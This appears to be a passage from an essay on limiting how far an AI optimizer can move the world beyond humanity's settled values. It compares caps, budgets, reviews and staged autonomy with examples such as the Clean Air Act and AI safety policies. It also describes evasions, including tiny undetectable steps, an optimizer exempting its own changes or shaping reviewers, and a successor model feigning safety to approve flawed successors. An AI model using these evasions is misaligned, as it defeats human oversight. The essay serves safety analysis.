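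The underlying disagreement continued. New Jersey lets people refuse the brain standard on religious grounds. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator until 2018. The commission responsible for the model law tried to revise it but suspended the work in 2023, 55 years after the Harvard proposal, because its members could not agree.

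Two famous controversies show that a society can use something widely for half a century without settling every moral question about it. They cannot establish how long such questions usually take to settle, because technologies that people accepted at once left no controversy to study. In both controversies, the situation stayed fairly stable while people argued. A brain-dead patient in 2020 was in much the same condition as one in 1970, so each decade's experience was still relevant in the next.

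### How fast AI is arriving

AI has given people much less time to adjust. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of US adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent over the same period. By February 2026, about one in four Americans used chatbots daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Even people who used a chatbot throughout this period were getting used to a system that kept changing.

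The share of people who never used AI fell by 13 points in seven months, a rate of about 22 points a year, whereas conservative answers in Downey's data fell by about 0.3 points a year. The roughly 70-fold difference between these rates means very little, because someone who starts asking a chatbot for recipes counts fully towards the first number and may have met no new moral question. It is fairer to conclude that a tenth of the population can take up a new habit between two rounds of the surveys that researchers use to detect lasting changes in opinion.

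In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Those who said too quickly included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall share at 63 per cent.

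The poll measures what people think of the pace, not whether their values have settled. A translator who fears for her job may say that AI is moving too fast while having firm views about everything it does. Another person may call the pace about right because he has never thought about it. To measure settling, pollsters would have to ask for verdicts on particular uses of AI, give people more information, and ask again later. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, which looks more like a shared verdict. They might still disagree about what counts as control in a particular case.

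Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively. This is some evidence against both the fear that people simply get used to whatever arrives and the hope that a few years of experience will produce agreement.

### Could people keep up?

One reply is that a society can act on settled law and custom long before its members agree in private. For example, doctors and families have had a workable rule on brain death for decades. Custom may also change faster than attitudes. Vaisey and Kiley found signs of lasting change in half of their sets of answers about religious behaviour, such as going to church, while 89 per cent of the sets about gender were consistent with settled dispositions.

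Law may then change opinion, as in Volokh's account of attitude change. Downey (2026) suggests that young people take the laws they grow up with as a moral baseline, so acceptance of a newly legal practice grows as they replace their elders. If this is right, law can widen agreement by shaping the people who will later judge it. An optimizer with influence over legislation could obtain a generation's approval in the same way. A law can also produce uniform verdicts simply because a legislature picked one reading of people's values, even though other readings may still diverge from it.

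A second reply is that small steps give people the experience they need to settle their values. Nobody in 1960 could have settled the fear of birth defects from IVF by thinking about it. This is the best argument for moving gradually. It also changes the two-speed model, because people begin to settle their values about a situation only after they have reached it.

Suppose that people who have lived with a situation for *L* years can judge anything within 10 units of it. If the world moves *v* units a year, the newest situation they have lived with for *L* years is *v* × *L* units behind the present, so they can judge the present only if *v* × *L* is no more than 10. At 2 units a year, *L* can be at most five years. If people need 20 years, the world can safely move only half a unit a year. If it keeps moving at 2, it leaves their range after five years. The edge of the range eventually starts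 to advance at 2 units a year as well, but by then it is 30 units behind the world and never catches up. Small steps therefore help keep the world within the range people can judge only if enough time passes between them.

AI might shorten that time by helping people deliberate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI mediator for small groups discussing social and political questions. The members wrote down their opinions, and the mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, then revised it in response to their criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Views within the groups often moved closer together afterwards.

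However, agreement at the end of a discussion may not last. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock found across 18 experiments that shifts in people's answers had shrunk to about half their original size after ten days. Those experiments used brief messages, so the effects of real deliberation might last longer. On the podcast Opinion Science, the political scientist Yamil Velez described using language models to write arguments tailored to each person's reasons for holding a view. People readily updated their beliefs about the facts, but only some of those changes affected their attitudes. An assistant that quickly corrects factual mistakes may therefore do little to settle the moral question.

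Some parts of settling a question also cannot go faster. If people take 20 years to settle a question, 5 arguing and 15 waiting to see how things turn out, an AI system that made the arguing ten times faster would reduce the total to 15.5 years. The fastest safe speed in the example above would rise from 0.5 to about 0.65 units a year. Better forecasts might replace some of the waiting, but people would then rely on predictions about an unfamiliar world, often made by the system whose plans they were judging.

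### When the optimizer helps people decide

A judgment can be settled however a person reached it, including with an AI system's help, just as a student who learned a proof from a teacher still understands it. But people want to use their settled judgments to check the optimizer. If the optimizer also chose the arguments that produced those judgments, their approval is much weaker evidence that its last step was good. Tessler and colleagues trained their mediator to write statements that group members would endorse. That aim is sensible for a mediator with no plans of its own but risky for an optimizer that needs people's approval for its next step.

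Researchers could test how much an assistant influences people's verdicts on a change. They could randomly assign people to one of two assistants, one briefed to argue for the change and the other against it, and ask everyone for a verdict some months later. If 80 per cent of the first group and 78 per cent of the second approved, the verdict would seem to depend little on the assistant. If the figures were 80 and 30 per cent, each group might hold its view very firmly, but mostly because of the assistant it had.

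Even a good result would leave some doubt, because assistants trained on similar data may omit the same considerations, and people who heard from both sides would still not hear them. A comparison group that deliberated without AI would be a stronger check, but waiting for it would give up most of the time that AI had saved. People could use this slower check on a sample of questions and accept assisted verdicts on the rest. The optimizer would then be acting on many judgments that nobody had independently confirmed, unless it slowed down to let the comparison group catch up.

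## Rules that limit the total distance

A slower optimizer gives people more time to judge each step, but it can still move a large total distance eventually. People could also limit that distance directly. Possible rules for this differ in what they measure and in how well they work when the world changes by itself or the people in charge make a mistake.

### Caps and budgets

The simplest rule is a cap on the distance from a fixed reference. If *x*₀ is the state of the world when the optimizer starts and *x*ₜ is its state after *t* steps, every step must satisfy

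*d*(*x*ₜ, *x*₀) ≤ *B*.

If *B* = 10 and each step moves 1 unit in the same direction, the optimizer can go no further after ten steps, even if the eleventh looks harmless. It can still make changes indefinitely within 10 units of the starting point.

A cumulative budget limits the sum of the steps instead:

*d*(*x*₁, *x*₀) + … + *d*(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) ≤ *B*.

If *d* obeys the triangle inequality, the total distance cannot exceed this sum, so a budget of 10 also keeps the world within 10 units of the start. People only have to record the length of each step, not compare today's world with one from decades ago. A budget of KL divergences does not give this protection, because the divergences of the steps can add up to far less than the total divergence.

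The drawback is that corrections also use up the budget. An optimizer that moves 1 unit out, finds that this was a mistake and moves back has used 2 units to end up where it began. Five such mistakes use up the whole budget, so the optimizer has a reason not to correct them. A budget is also easier to evade with tiny steps. If nobody can detect a change smaller than 0.05, a thousand steps of 0.04 could take the world 40 units away without using any of the recorded budget, whereas anyone checking a cap would notice the total distance long before that.

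A fixed reference also becomes outdated, and it includes whatever was wrong with the world when people chose it. A cap on distance from American society in 1850 could have ruled out the abolition of slavery. Designers can reduce this problem by not counting improvements that everyone already wants, so a hospital could cut its infection rate to zero without using any of its cap. But this doesn't help with errors that nobody has recognised yet.

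### When every option is unfamiliar

The world also changes without the optimizer, so a cap on all change can be reached even if the optimizer does nothing. This gives the optimizer a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, like the agent that stops the rain from filling the reservoir. If the cap counts only changes the optimizer causes, the world can still leave the settled range while the optimizer stays within the cap.

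A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* noted that sometimes every option lies outside past experience. That includes doing nothing, since a hospital that changes nothing during an epidemic of a new disease is still in a situation it has never faced.

In the discussion of Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), a post about AI systems that help to choose their successors, a participant suggested giving a system a list of acceptable situations and having it revert to a safe baseline policy in all others. People would lengthen the list over time. If it were too short, the system would fail at its task, which people could see and fix.

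This works only where a safe baseline exists, and a car on a winding road has none. Developers of a system that keeps stopping would also be tempted to lengthen the list until the system became useful, even with unchecked entries. Where there is no safe baseline, the optimizer could choose the option on which reasonable interpretations of human values disagree least, or the one that is easiest to reverse. A cap on the optimizer's own contribution still helps by limiting how much stranger it can make the world, but it cannot make the world familiar again.

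### A shared limit on air pollution

Since 1977, the U.S. Clean Air Act has limited the total increase in pollution above a fixed baseline. Many parts of the country have cleaner air than the national standards require, and without a further limit, one factory after another could add pollution until the air only just met those standards. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* (2013) defines an area's baseline as the concentration of a pollutant at the time of the first permit application there. State plans must keep pollution from rising above that baseline by more than a "maximum allowable" increase, and the U.S. Code also sets a ceiling on the total concentration.

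For the annual average of sulphur dioxide, the allowed increase is 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most of these areas and only 2 in large national parks. If each new power station adds 3 micrograms, only six can open in an ordinary area. A rule that measured each increase from the level just before the station opened would allow every station, because each adds only 3.

The baseline is less firm than this suggests. Its date depends on when the first big polluter applies for a permit, so pollution that small sources added before then becomes part of the baseline. Officials must also decide how large an area each baseline covers, and states can reclassify some areas to allow a larger increase. In *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, Stensvaag traces many such complications to the drafting of the law and its regulations, and to how people interpreted them over the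 first 30 years.

Critics of the programme think it is unnecessary and see it as a way to hold back growth in the southern Sun Belt. Oren (2018), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, concedes that it has flaws but argues that it protects national parks and guards against local pollution "hot spots". His defence is fairly convincing, because a national standard alone would let the cleanest places become much more polluted.

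Under the law, officials can measure pollution in micrograms and refuse a permit to anyone who would exceed the shared limit. A limit on drift would lack both advantages. If 100 companies each ran an optimizer with its own cap of 10 units, and all pushed the same way, the world could move 1,000 units while every company stayed within its cap. A shared cap needs someone to divide it among the companies and stop those that take too much.

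Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for rules because a company can change them whenever it likes, and if it did stop alone, its competitors could use up the rest of the shared limit. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

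### Two tests for every step

A rule can also test each step against both the last state and the original:

*d*(*x*ₜ, *x*ₜ₋₁) ≤ *s* and *d*(*x*ₜ, *x*₀) ≤ *B*.

With *s* = 1 and *B* = 10, the limit on single steps prevents a leap of 8 units, which the cap alone would permit. The cap prevents an eleventh step in the same direction. The world can still move from one edge of the permitted region to the other, ending up 20 units from an earlier state, so *B* should be small enough that the whole region lies inside the settled range.

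Besides testing distance, people can test whether a new state is better than earlier ones. In the self-torturer example, with the same values for money and pain as before, the best setting is 100, where the arrangement is worth 50. Suppose he can detect only losses greater than 1, and refuses the next setting only if he detects a loss.

| He compares the next setting with | He stops at | The arrangement is then worth |
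|---|---|---|
| The current setting | 1,000 | −184 |
| Setting 0 | 403 | −0.8 |
| Every earlier setting | 130 | 49 |

No single advance makes him worse off by as much as 0.5, so comparing neighbouring settings never stops him. Comparing the next setting with setting 0 as well prevents a disaster but lets him lose everything he has gained. He keeps nearly all of it only if he also compares each new setting with the best one he has passed. A society cannot go back and try its earlier states, as he can with old settings. It would have to rely on records and memories, which are much poorer evidence.

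### Successors that must beat all their predecessors

Demski's post applies repeated selection to AI systems that answer questions. People ask each system which distribution of possible successors would be safe to choose from, and how to score the candidates. A quantilizer then uses the answers to select the next system. If a successor drawn from the safe distribution has a chance *c* of being catastrophic, one drawn from the top-scoring fraction *q* has a chance of at most *c*/*q*. This limit weakens with every round, as it does for other quantilizers.

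Demski also doubts that the limit is very useful even in one round. Many value systems are as coherent as the one people want, and a random candidate might easily have one of them, so catastrophic candidates may be more common than good ones. If catastrophic candidates make up 1 per cent of the distribution and the quantilizer has to pick from the top 0.1 per cent to find a good one, *c*/*q* is 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

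A comment on *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes a stopping rule. The search starts among systems close to a trusted one, with closeness preferably measured by how similar their answers are. Each successor must be better than the current system and all past ones, perhaps in several ways at once, such as the quality of its answers and how safe its reasoning looks. Its estimated risk of catastrophe must also be significantly lower, for example half as high. The process halts if no candidate passes.

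If the first round has a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe and each later round has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 0.2 per cent, however many rounds there are. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rounds would be about 63 per cent. The risk also has to fall fast enough. If round *k* had a risk of 0.1/*k* per cent, the sum of the risks would have no upper limit, even though each round would be safer than the last.

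These totals are accurate only if the estimates are, and the estimates come from earlier systems in the chain. Suppose the fifth successor has learned to give answers that sound safe, so its estimated risk is 0.006 per cent when its true risk is 20 per cent. If it joins the chain and turns out badly, it will help to choose and assess the sixth, and may rate a successor with the same fault as safer still. The recorded estimates would continue to halve, and their sum would stay below 0.2 per cent. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 50 rounds would be about 40 per cent.

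Keeping the original system as a judge throughout would prevent a bad successor from approving the next one on its own. But the original might not understand candidates far more advanced than itself, and it would miss any error it shared with them. The proposal also gives no argument that risk would halve each time, which Demski wrote would be nice to have but did not see how to make. The rule describes well what a safe chain would need, but it does not solve the hardest part, which is estimating the risk.

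### Pulling part of the way back

A steady pull back towards the start also limits the total distance, even if the optimizer never stops moving. If each step adds 1 unit and removes a tenth of the distance so far, the total never exceeds 10 units, because at 10 units a step would remove as much as it adds.

Expiry dates could have this effect in practice. If an AI system gains one new permission a year and a tenth of its permissions lapse each year, it can never hold more than ten. People might renew some of them, which would weaken the pull, and routinely renewing all of them would remove it.

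The limit also depends on the push staying the same. Earlier changes often make later ones easier. For example, a company that has automated its accounts can automate its purchasing more cheaply. If each step adds 1 unit plus 5 per cent of the existing distance, the limit doubles to 20. If each step adds 1 unit plus 10 per cent, the pull cancels only the extra 10 per cent, and the distance grows by 1 unit every step.

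Pulling everything back by the same fraction removes good changes along with bad ones. A health service, for example, would not want to undo a tenth of its vaccinations each year. People would have to exempt some changes, and an optimizer that helped choose the exemptions could gradually exempt enough of its own changes to escape the limit.

### Renewing the reference after a review

A compromise between fixed and moving references is to move the reference only after a deliberate review. Between reviews, the optimizer can move at most 10 units from the reference. When it reaches that limit, people examine everything that has changed since the last review and decide whether to accept the present state as the new reference. Ten approvals would allow 100 units of drift, so this does not limit the total. But somebody has to look at each 10 units of change as a whole and take responsibility for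 accepting it, which nobody has to do when a training procedure resets its reference automatically.

By the fifth review, though, the reviewers will have lived with the results of the first four. If the optimizer has shaped their judgment, their approval may show only that they have got used to the changes. To guard against this, each group of reviewers could write down what would make them refuse the next renewal. Later reviewers could overrule these conditions but would have to explain why. They could also compare the present with every earlier reference and consult the people least affected by the changes. None of this is certain to work, since the conditions may reflect the prejudices of the reviewers who wrote them.

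Some AI safety rules already compare a new model with an earlier one, and the choice of earlier model determines whether small increases can add up unnoticed. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company compared each new model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment. It had to do another comprehensive assessment if effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had increased fourfold or if six months of improvements had accumulated.

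If each new model has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third has about 4.1 times the effective compute of the last assessed model and needs a full assessment. Comparing each model with the previous one would give 1.6 every time. Measuring from the last assessed model is therefore a good way to catch small steps, although Anthropic did the comparing itself. The company's 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which replaced the earlier policy, relies on published Risk Reports and says the company aims to have independent outsiders review them.

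The European Union's rules come closer to allowing a chain. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter that applies to a small number of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Developers who sign the code normally have to let outside experts test such a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for a similarly safe model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

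If every exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, and each scored 1 point higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities, the tenth would score 10 points above the model that outsiders had tested. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a reference model to have completed the full risk assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the chapter appeared. This should prevent a chain that rests on comparisons alone. It is less clear whether a model that skipped only the outside testing could become the next reference. If it could, several generations might pass without an outsider testing any of them. Requiring outside tests of every reference model would prevent this.

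### Steps that people can undo

Distance matters less if people can always go back. A rule that protects this ability has to limit the effort of the whole return, because a path can be hard to reverse even when each step was easy to reverse at the time. If each step takes a day to undo, and people insist on being able to get back to the start within 30 days, the optimizer has to stop after 30 steps. The rule is then a cap on total distance, measured in the effort needed to return.

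The effort needed to reverse the steps can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose a city closes its bus routes one at a time as self-driving taxis replace them. Restoring one route takes a few drivers and vehicles. By the time the last route closes, the depots may have become flats, nobody may be training drivers, and people may have moved to homes that no bus ever served. Occasionally running the old service for a week would show how much of it the city could still restore. It would also preserve some of the skills, though the city would have to pay for a system it hoped never to need.

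Some changes cannot be undone. Many useful steps involve an invention, for example, and nobody can make the world forget one. Even when a change can be undone, people have to want to undo it, and a society that has grown used to its new conditions might not. Reversibility therefore protects well against mistakes that people can recognise, but it does little if their idea of what counts as a mistake gradually changes.

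### Loosening control in stages

People could also make the size of the next step depend on evidence about the last one. Utah is trying something similar in medicine. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot that began in 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. At first, physicians approve every renewal. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, after 250 renewals in a class of drugs, the system may prescribe in that class without prior approval, and physicians then check a random sample of about 10 per cent. The legal scholar Michelle Mello describes an intermediate stage in which physicians review 1,000 cases after the fact.

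Results from the pilot's first five months came out in May, while it was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. This means they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state has begun an independent review. Earlier, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

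The pilot limits how far the system's role can expand, as well as how fast. The system may not issue new prescriptions, change treatments or handle addictive drugs, no matter how little supervision it has. Patients whose requests it turns down have a safe fallback: they can talk to a doctor by video, as happened to the reporter who tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

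Reviewing 250 renewals offers weaker protection than it seems. Even if physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reviewing a set number of cases also doesn't ensure good results unless there is a standard to meet, such as a maximum rate of disagreement. The state can require changes if it sees risks, so the move to the next stage need not be automatic. But physicians who see hundreds of the system's recommendations may come to share its habits, and agreement would then rise without the system getting any better. Having some physicians decide without seeing the recommendation would provide a more stable comparison.

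The pilot mostly measures whether a machine matches doctors on a task they already understand. Finding out whether patients' and doctors' values had settled could take years, and an optimizer that waited for the answer each time would move very slowly.

### The long reflection

The extreme version of waiting is to stop until people have worked out what they value. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call this the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity first has to survive a dangerous period that began in 1945, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. MacAskill, quoted in the essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, says that once people had reduced the risk of extinction to "basically zero", they might spend thousands or even tens of thousands of years working out what matters before making an irreversible decision such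 as whether to settle other stars.

The argument for a pause is strongest for decisions that nobody can undo. If the future could last for millions of years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up a small part of it, while a mistaken choice could spoil all the rest. But people alive during the delay would bear much of the burden, especially if the pause also held back safe improvements.

The pause would also begin late. Reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing would probably take powerful new technology and great changes in how countries deal with each other. That would take many steps, so by the time society stopped to reflect, it might already have left the range where its members' judgments were firm. Someone would then have to enforce the pause everywhere, because a single group that left for another star could end it. An authority strong enough to prevent that could also decide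 which conclusions people were free to reach.

Time alone would not settle every question either. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and each would take the world it was born into as normal. If they ended in agreement, it might be because the arguments were good or because each generation inherited the same assumptions. Some questions also take experience to answer, such as whether the early fears about IVF were justified, and a society that changed nothing would never gain that experience. Small experiments could provide some of it, as long as people could end them and the rest of the society stayed the same.

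Others doubt the reflection would need to be long, since an AI system that shared human values could do most of the thinking quickly. But people would first have to know that the system shared their values, and they could not rely on its conclusions to find out. A more modest pause would cover only irreversible decisions on which reasonable interpretations of human values conflict, and let everything else continue under ordinary limits. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were irreversible, and small steps could make an outcome irreversible before anyone had formally chosen it.
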